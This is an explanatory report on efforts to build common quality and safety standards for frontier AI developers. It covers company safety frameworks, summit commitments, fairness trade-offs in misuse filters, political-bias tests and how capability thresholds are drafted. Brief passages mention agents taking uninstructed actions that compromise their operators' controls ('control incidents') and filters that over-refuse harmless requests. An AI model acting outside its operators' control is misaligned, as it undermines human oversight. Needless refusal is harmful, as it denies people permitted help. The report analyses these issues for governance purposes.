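# Quality and safety standards for frontier AI across competing developers

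## What a common standard is and what exists today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, work through long tasks without a person prompting each step. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level of capability. There are only a few such companies. They are based in different countries and sell to many of the same customers, and each decides largely by its own rules when a model is safe enough to release.

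A common standard would replace some of those private rules with a written requirement, with a way to test it, that applies in the same form to several developers. It can cover any quality dimension, meaning any respect in which a model or its development can be good or bad, such as safety, effectiveness, fairness or timeliness. As of December 2026, no common standard covers every frontier developer on any of these dimensions, although companies and governments are building several. Most of that work concerns safety, and the safety work focuses on a few severe harms, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act outside their operators' control.

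### Four kinds of document

People use "standard" loosely for at least four things, which differ in who writes them, whom they cover and what happens to a company that ignores them.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and how it responds when it finds them. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by December of that year. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. All twelve frameworks allow the developer to revise them.

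In a voluntary commitment, several companies publicly make the same promise, usually with governments present. A company that breaks the promise mainly risks its reputation.

Technical standards are more detailed. A standards body defines the terms, the procedure and sometimes the pass mark precisely enough that two independent testers can run the same test and compare results. Using the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

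A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, but it may leave the technical content open. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe the thresholds they use, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. A law like this can make each company's framework binding without holding companies to the same rules.

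### From requirement to consequence

A working standard needs five parts: a requirement, a measure, a threshold, a check and a consequence. Car safety in the United States has all five. The requirement is that a car protect its occupants in a collision. To measure this, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, as described in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The threshold is set by federal limits on the forces that the dummies record. The agency crashes cars itself to check manufacturers' claims, and the consequence of failing the standard is a recall. If each manufacturer could choose its own wall and speed, every car might pass and buyers would learn nothing from the results.

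For a frontier model, the same chain might start with the requirement that a developer not release a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon unless adequate safeguards are in place. To measure that ability, testers ask the model expert-written questions or check whether novices do better with it than without it. The same model can score differently depending on the evaluation harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget testers use.

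Companies already define their thresholds differently, so the same evidence could meet one company's threshold but not another's. In the framework texts that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, while Google DeepMind's comparable level depends on how much expected harm the model adds.

Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a developer meets a standard. The developer, a government or a third-party assessor can do it. A third-party assessor is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims. A failed assessment needs a consequence, such as a delayed release, a fine or the loss of a contract.

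AI agents act in the world as well as answering questions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they behave. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### From company policies to rival schemes

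The first safety framework dates from September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the UK summit at Bletchley Park that November.

Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a shared set of voluntary commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each also agreed to assess risks across a model's life, to set thresholds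 beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The Seoul commitments can fairly be described as a promise by each company to write its own standard. Of the five links, they provide a shared requirement and leave most of the rest to the companies. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It also chooses its own measures, subject to a general condition that someone should be able to tell whether a threshold has been breached. It has to explain how outsiders take part in checking, "if at all", and the text includes no penalty.

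Not all the companies complied even with that. Four more joined after the summit, but METR's December 2025 list, published ten months after the deadline, includes frameworks from only ten of the original sixteen. It has none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

Legal duties followed in 2025. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August, with a Code of Practice to explain the duties. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September.

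Several new schemes emerged in 2026. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that is run or funded by an industry and that writes and applies rules for its own members. Later in September, the heads of several American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a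 federal response, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported.

The text released on 9 November is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) by the Élysée and *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) by the Government of the Netherlands. The Dutch version lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. They committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, which implies that they do not have such a framework yet.

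These schemes have few members in common. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk among the Washington signatories, but none of them appears on the Paris list. Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere signed in Paris but are not among the Washington signatories in that article. Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to both groups and to the planned industry body.

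### The bodies that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that frontier AI developers support. Its members identify good practice, fund research and, since March 2025, share information about vulnerabilities and threats under a formal agreement. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists 2025 operating revenue of $3 million and a board drawn from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum can help members agree on good practice, but its stated mandates give it no power to punish members that don't follow it, and it has no authority over companies that don't join.

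The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small government office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025, keeping much the same role, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its official name changed again after an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the new name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office evaluates models for national security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards. It works with developers by agreement, including the three companies named in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its published remit gives it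 no power to demand a model, stop a release or fine anyone.

CAISI is also short of money and leadership. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. However, in October CAISI and two security agencies did issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Broadly, an incident is an event in which a model, or a failure in handling it, causes or nearly causes serious harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies define a "control incident" more narrowly, as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises its operator's controls. Under this definition, an attacker who tricks an agent into doing damage has not caused a control incident, even though the damage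 may be the same.

The AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the UK's science and technology ministry. Its staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, and develop testing methods. It is much better funded than CAISI but also depends on developers to give it access to their models. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

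The formal standards bodies are older and work across most of industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards organisations, whose experts draft documents by consensus. They publish joint standards on AI, including one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but do not themselves inspect or certify companies. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. They also write standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching part of EU law. None of these bodies can oblige a developer to adopt a standard, and drafting by consensus is slow compared with the pace of new model releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared company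 frameworks with risk-management standards and made recommendations for frontier AI standards that had yet to be written.

### Why nobody sets rules for all developers

Fragmentation means that developers follow different rules, tests and authorities, and some follow none. This is partly because they are based in different countries. The sixteen Seoul companies are headquartered in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. A government can regulate companies at home and products sold in its market, but it has no general authority over how a company trains a model abroad.

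Governments are also competitors. CAISI's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing American dominance of international standards, so other countries seem unlikely to accept it as a neutral source of rules for everyone. The Paris text lacked the two states with the most influence over frontier developers, since neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

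Rivalry among the companies adds to the difficulty. A developer that holds a model back for a long test loses time in the market if a competitor skips the test. Each developer also has reason to prefer a standard that resembles what it already does, since the others would then have to change.

Developers' control of the evidence seems to be the hardest obstacle to remove. They have the weights, the training records and the results of internal tests, and anyone drafting a threshold needs to know what models can do. The Seoul text lets signatories withhold sensitive commercial information from the public where disclosure would do disproportionate harm, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The Associated Press noted that the large developers can also limit independent evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations. Governments have not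 always been more open. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the White House had not released the document.

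## Choosing quality dimensions, with fairness as the hard case

Most of the schemes now being developed started with safety, and specifically with a few severe harms. People want much more than that from a model, so whoever drafts a common standard has to decide which other qualities to include. Medicine, software engineering and the US government's work on AI risk have each produced a list of qualities, and the lists differ widely.

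### Three published lists

The Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) set six aims for American health care: it should be safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable. Safe care avoids injuring patients with the treatment meant to help them. Effective care gives evidence-based services to everyone who could benefit and withholds them from people who probably wouldn't. Equitable care doesn't vary in quality with a patient's gender, ethnicity, location or income.

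Software engineers have a much longer list. ISO/IEC (2023) published standard 25059, a quality model for AI systems that extends an older model for ordinary software. ISO is preparing a second edition, and voting on the draft closed in March 2026. The European text of that draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), divides nine broad product characteristics into more than forty narrower ones. Its stated purpose is to give companies consistent terms and a checklist for finding gaps in their own quality requirements.

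NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should do its job correctly and reliably, not endanger people, and withstand attacks and other shocks. Someone should be accountable for it and open about how it works, and people should be able to understand its outputs. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly. NIST treats the first characteristic, validity and reliability, as the basis for the others.

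| Quality | Institute of Medicine | Draft ISO/IEC 25059, from CEN | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aim | Characteristic | Characteristic |
| Effectiveness | Aim | Functional suitability, reliability | Valid and reliable |
| Fit to the person served | Aim (patient-centred) | Interaction capability | No separate entry |
| Timeliness | Aim | Response time, under performance efficiency | No separate entry |
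| Efficiency | Aim | Performance efficiency | No separate entry |
| Fairness | Aim (equitable) | Only in a note to another term | Characteristic |
| Transparency | A route to trust, under safety | Sub-characteristic | Characteristic |
| Privacy | Confidentiality, in passing | Confidentiality, under security | Characteristic |
| Security | No separate entry | Characteristic | Characteristic |

The most useful lesson from health care is probably that safety is only one part of quality, since a model that declines every request is safe but useless. The Institute of Medicine's definition of effectiveness reflects this by covering underuse as well as overuse, and a misuse filter that blocks a chemistry student's homework is a kind of underuse. Its definition of equity also applies to AI almost unchanged, with "answers" in place of "care", as does its advice on tracking. Its committee wanted an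 annual public report on all six aims, because without one neither patients nor policymakers could tell whether quality was improving.

Other parts transfer badly to AI. The committee could start from a purpose that everyone in health care shares, reducing illness, injury and disability. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so they have no agreed outcome to be measured against. When medical care causes harm, it also mostly harms the patient, while a misused model can harm people who have never heard of it. Patient-centredness therefore has to be adapted with care, because a good doctor fits treatment to the patient's wishes, but a model's user may be the source of the danger.

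The committee expected its aims to support one another most of the time, but NIST says that trade-offs are usual in AI. For example, techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which then affects fairness. NIST adds that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without settling it, and it leaves the choice of measures and exact thresholds to human judgment. The lists therefore give a drafter little more than the topics a standard should cover.

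### Five tests for a dimension

An important quality can still be a poor subject for a common standard. Five tests help determine whether a quality dimension is ready for one.

1. Developers, buyers and regulators agree on a definition.
2. A measure gives about the same result when different developers apply it to the same model.
3. Someone can defend the threshold with a reason other than that current models happen to pass it.
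4. An outsider can check the result without taking the developer's word for it.
5. The measure still works after publication, when developers can train towards it.

The last two pull against each other. Publishing every question makes checking easy, but it also hands developers the exam paper.

Transparency does well on most of these. ISO/IEC define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a system reaches the relevant people, and a standard can replace the vague "appropriate" with a list of items. NIST published such a draft in July 2026, with templates for public documentation and lists of fields that developers should or could fill in. An outsider can see at once whether a field is empty, but not whether its contents are true. Developers can also fill fields with boilerplate, and a fully documented model may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair.

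Security has a settled vocabulary of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but how to measure it is less settled because the result of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, time and access. Two testers could both apply the threshold "secure against an expert with a week and no inside help", but not "secure" alone. Testers can resist gaming by publishing the kinds of attack they use and keeping the specific attacks private. Robustness has a similar problem. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as keeping up correct performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test until the circumstances are specified.

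Privacy has several dimensions, which in NIST's account include freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and people's control over facts about themselves. A tester can measure a narrow part of this, such as how often a model reproduces personal details from its training data. Outsiders can't properly check the result without knowing what the training data contained, which developers rarely disclose. A developer could also block the published test strings without fixing the underlying leak.

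Measuring efficiency requires measuring effectiveness first. Anyone can time an answer and see what it cost, but the Institute of Medicine defined waste as spending that brings the patient no benefit, and by that definition a cheap wrong answer is wasteful. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 adds environmental sustainability, which an outsider can't check without the developer's energy data. There is no obvious reason to set a minimum for efficiency. Buyers can decide what an answer is worth to them, so comparable figures would serve them better than a pass mark.

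Fairness does poorly on all five tests, and the first problem is defining it. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and applications, and that a system with balanced predictions can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. ISO/IEC 25059 mentions fairness only in a note, as one of about a dozen things that count towards "societal and ethical risk mitigation". The reluctance to define fairness is partly political, but there is also a mathematical obstacle.

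### Why fairness criteria conflict

The obstacle became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

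*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why, using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to compare several definitions of fairness. Predictive parity, which Northpointe defended, requires that the same share of high-risk defendants in each group go on to reoffend. Error rate balance, which ProPublica wanted, requires each group to have the same rates of false alarms and misses. Statistical parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity can't also satisfy error rate balance.

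The same arithmetic applies to the filters that developers use to block misuse. Suppose a filter screens requests from two groups of users, and half of group A's requests are harmful, compared with a fifth of group B's. In both groups, 80% of the requests it blocks are harmful (a precision of 0.8) and it lets through 20% of the harmful requests (a miss rate of 0.2), so by those two measures it treats the groups identically.

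To find the false-alarm rate, call the harmful share of a group's requests p. The filter catches p × (1 − miss rate) of all requests correctly. For each correct block, it makes (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrongly blocked requests as a share of all requests, and dividing by the harmless share, 1 − p, gives the formula in Chouldechova's paper:

false-alarm rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (1 − miss rate)

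For group A this is (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B it is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05. The filter wrongly blocks 20% of harmless requests from group A and 5% from group B.

For example, say groups A and B each send 1,000 requests. In group A, 500 are harmful, and the filter catches 400 of these but also blocks 100 of the 500 harmless ones. In group B, 200 are harmful, and the filter catches 160 of these but also blocks 40 of the 800 harmless ones. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, only because other people in group A send more harmful requests.

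The developer could try to cut group A's false-alarm rate to 5%. If precision stays at 0.8, the formula implies that the miss rate rises to 80%, so the filter would let through 400 of the 500 harmful requests. If the miss rate stays at 20%, precision in group A has to rise to about 94%. That requires a better filter for group A, and a block would then be weaker evidence of misuse in group B than in group A. Statistical parity would be an even stranger goal, because the filter now blocks 50% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's, and equalising those shares would mean blocking more harmless requests from B or letting through more harmful ones from A.

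*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the requests scored 0.3 are harmful. The second is that harmful requests have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmless requests do too. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

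This can be proved with a little algebra. Suppose harmful requests average a score of x and harmless requests a score of y in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, which calibration makes equal to p. The equation px + (1 − p)y = p must therefore hold for two different values of p. Both sides are straight lines in p, so they must be equal for every p. Setting p to 0 gives y = 0, and setting it to 1 gives x = 1. Every harmless request therefore scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

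Requiring only approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The second case may apply to misuse filters, since harmful requests could be rare in every group. With base rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the same precision and miss rate as before, the false-alarm rates are about 0.2% and 0.02%. The difference is tiny in percentage points, but one rate is still ten times the other. A standard that requires "similar" error rates therefore has to specify whether they are compared by difference or by ratio.

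The base rate is open to dispute because it depends on people labeling requests as harmful. Reviewers who misread one group's slang will record too much misuse for that group, and the resulting figures could look fair by any of these definitions and still be wrong.

### What developers measure

Developers' published bias tests mostly measure something other than fairness. Developers release a system card with a model to describe its tests. In two recent cards from Anthropic, the section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a public test called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

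The benchmark consists of short multiple-choice questions about people who differ in, say, age or religion. In some questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is that it can't be determined. A model that instead picks the older person as the forgetful one is relying on a stereotype. Other questions do contain the answer, to detect models that always choose "can't be determined". The questions reflect American stereotypes. They have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

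Political bias has received more attention, and in late 2025 two rival developers published tests of it within five weeks of each other. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI".

The earlier of the two, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts produced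 more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, though most conversations are not about politics.

OpenAI tested only its own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models from five developers. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help on opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The main score is the share of pairs in which the model engaged with both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

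The ranking near the top means little. Only three points separate the leading four models, and when GPT-5 graded the same answers as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the original grader, the two disagreed on 8% of pairs. Human graders disagreed with one another more often, 15% of the time, so switching to people would not obviously help. The models were also tested under different conditions. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which told them to be even-handed in the way the test rewards. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

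Llama 4's low score is harder to dismiss as noise, but it still depended on the definition of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a smaller check on 250 prompts, in which the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

The models ranked differently on secondary measures. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers and Grok 4 in 34%, but Opus refused 5% of requests while Grok refused almost none. Anthropic ran the whole test itself, and eleven days after publication it corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28% to 35%. The correction moved Sonnet from behind Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just ahead of both.

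The two tests also use different definitions of bias. A model does well on Anthropic's main measure if, when asked for one-sided essays, it writes equally strong ones for left and right. OpenAI mainly examines how a model answers loaded questions, and penalises it for echoing the user's slant. A model could do well on one test and poorly on the other, and neither company proposed a pass mark. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test and any developer can train on it. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions, which makes its test harder to train on but also harder to check.

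### Which task, which people, which language

COMPAS makes one kind of prediction about one population, and the courts can check it after two years. A frontier model can be used for tasks as different as ranking job applicants and translating a medical leaflet. Measuring its fairness on one task reveals little about its fairness on the other, and an essay or a piece of advice may have no correct answer against which to count errors. The theorems about base rates apply when a model sorts or scores people, but they can't be used to judge whether its account of abortion law is balanced.

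A standard for general-purpose models has to choose tasks and decide how much each counts. Anthropic gave every political topic equal weight in its test. A model that scored 98% on 140 topics and 40% on the other 10 would average 94%, the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.5, even if those 10 topics dominated an election. Anthropic suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them, but those weights would change from month to month and between countries.

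The relevant groups also vary by country, so a test built around American racial categories will miss caste in India. Both political tests started from the United States. OpenAI said early results suggested that its five faults also appear in other regions. This is some evidence that the categories apply outside the United States, but it does not show whether a model is equally balanced in Hindi and English. A model can also be unfair without any political slant if its answers are worse in one language than in another.

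Fairness is also hard for developers to measure. A hospital usually knows its patients' age and sex, but a developer often doesn't know a user's ethnicity or religion, and collecting that information to check for unfairness would create a privacy problem. Developers can instead change only a name or a pronoun in a prompt and compare the answers. This finds cases where a model's answers differ because of who someone seems to be, but not cases where a filter misclassifies text because of how a group actually writes. Comparisons between small groups also need enough examples to rule out chance.

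Finally, the developer may not control the outcome. A business that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model chooses the applicants, the instructions and what happens to low scorers. A standard for the developer can cover the model's behaviour on a specified hiring test, but the business has to share responsibility for the actual hiring.

### Two legal definitions

Governments have not agreed on what a fair model is either. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. A model should be truthful, and should be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The practices the order objects to include manipulating how a model's outputs represent race or sex. That December, the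 Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

EU non-discrimination law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The disadvantage need not be intended, and the directives set no numerical limit. Courts decide whether the justification is good enough. The protected characteristics and the areas of life covered vary between directives.

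A model that ranks job applicants might place women lower on average. Under EU law, an employer using it might need to justify the ranking or change it. If the developer adjusted the model to even out the results, a US federal buyer could ask whether it had manipulated the output. The conflict isn't inevitable, since the American order also treats discrimination by race or sex as objectionable and applies only to federal purchases. A developer could also configure the product differently for each customer. But neither government's definition would work as the other's passing standard, and neither closely matches predictive parity, error rate balance or statistical parity.

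In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is revising the framework. The instruction, as NIST reports it, doesn't mention fairness by name, so it is unclear what will happen to fairness, the seventh characteristic on NIST's list.

### A reporting method or a pass mark

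One response is to standardise how developers report fairness and leave the judgment to others. This is quite practical for a filter or any other yes-or-no classifier. A developer would run the classifier on an agreed, labelled sample and publish four counts for each group: harmful requests blocked, harmful requests missed, harmless requests blocked and harmless requests allowed. Anyone could then calculate every yes-or-no criterion above from those counts. The same report would let a European regulator look at false alarms and an American agency look at precision.

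This approach also suits the state of the science. Anthropic said there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it, and called for a shared industry standard for measurement. A common method could standardize the prompts, the system prompt, the grader and the weights, which would remove several of the doubts about the 2025 comparison. NIST has been more cautious. Its planned draft on AI testing will offer a general framework without focusing on specific methods, so the draft alone would not make two developers' fairness figures comparable.

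The objection to reporting alone is that it may change nothing. A developer can publish a poor score and keep selling its model, and few buyers will know how to interpret a table of error rates. A pass mark gives a purchaser or regulator something to act on. It also stops a developer from emphasising whichever definition of fairness makes its model look best.

The impossibility results rule out equality on several measures at once, but they don't rule out a minimum level of performance for every group. A standard could require a filter to catch at least 80% of harmful requests and wrongly block no more than 10% of harmless ones in each group. The filter in the worked example would fail because of its 20% false-alarm rate in group A, but the developer could fix that without making the filter worse for group B. This approach still allows some inequality between groups that meet the minimum,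 and someone has to justify choosing 10% over 5% or 15%. It seems defensible for narrow tasks where people broadly agree on what counts as an error.

The case for a pass mark is much weaker for political even-handedness. Anthropic observed that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass, and said it had compromised between thoroughness and an impossibly high bar. A legal threshold set that way would turn a drafter's choice of dimensions into a rule about acceptable political speech, and the governments most interested in setting one disagree about what it should require.

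## Writing safety requirements that fit every developer

Governments that disagree about what makes a model fair can still agree that it shouldn't help anyone start an epidemic. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), jurisdictions generally acknowledge the severe risks that safety frameworks address. To write a requirement, a drafter has to name the harm, describe how it could happen, set a capability threshold, choose the test that shows a model has crossed it, state which safeguards are then required, and specify who decides.

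### The parts of a safety requirement

The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features when deciding which harms belong in a safety framework: the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do, the harm is severe and widespread, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. There is no standard threshold for "severe". The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The American emergency agency's definition gives no figure. A common standard would need a figure, because without one a developer could leave out a scenario by calling it too small.

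Analysts then work out the path to the harm, a process known as threat modelling. They can start from a disaster and ask how a model might contribute, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum says good threat modelling usually does both. For a biological weapon, the path runs roughly from choosing an agent to obtaining, producing and releasing it. The path matters because a model may remove only some of the obstacles. If novices can already find written instructions but fail in the laboratory, a model that can diagnose a failed experiment helps them far more than one that only repeats the instructions.

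The capability threshold states how much help is too much, for whom, and compared with what. Testers need evidence that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes, included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. A question set is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice could do the work. A trial with people more closely resembles the actual risk, but it is slow and usually small.

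A small trial may be too imprecise to show whether a model crosses a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point rise in novices' success rate, and a trial has 50 people with the model and 50 without. If 10% of each group succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the trial can't rule out a 10-point effect even if the model gives no help. With 200 people in each group, the margin falls to about 6 points. The requirement therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear.

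In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A rule that required proof before stricter controls applied would have allowed weaker controls during those weeks.

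Astra also shows why it matters who makes the decisions. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model, but OpenAI decided which level it had reached. Under the company's framework, an internal safety advisory group approves threat models. A common standard could leave such decisions with the developer, but it should at least specify whether the people who make them can also be responsible for the launch date.

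Put together, a requirement might read like this, with invented numbers:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall run a trial in which people with an undergraduate science education attempt a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work behind a known biological weapon. The model crosses the threshold if people who use it succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than people who use only tools available in 2023, or if the trial cannot rule out a difference of that size. The developer shall then withhold the model until an assessor outside its product team confirms that skilled testers, given a month, could not bypass the safeguards to get the same help.

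Almost every phrase in it is open to dispute, and the leading developers have already written several of them differently.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

METR collected the wording Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using in December 2025. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The December texts still show which choices a common standard would have to settle.

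| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Main threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
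| Higher threshold | Substantially helps state programmes with moderate resources | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | METR quotes only one level |
| Point of comparison | Fixed at 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
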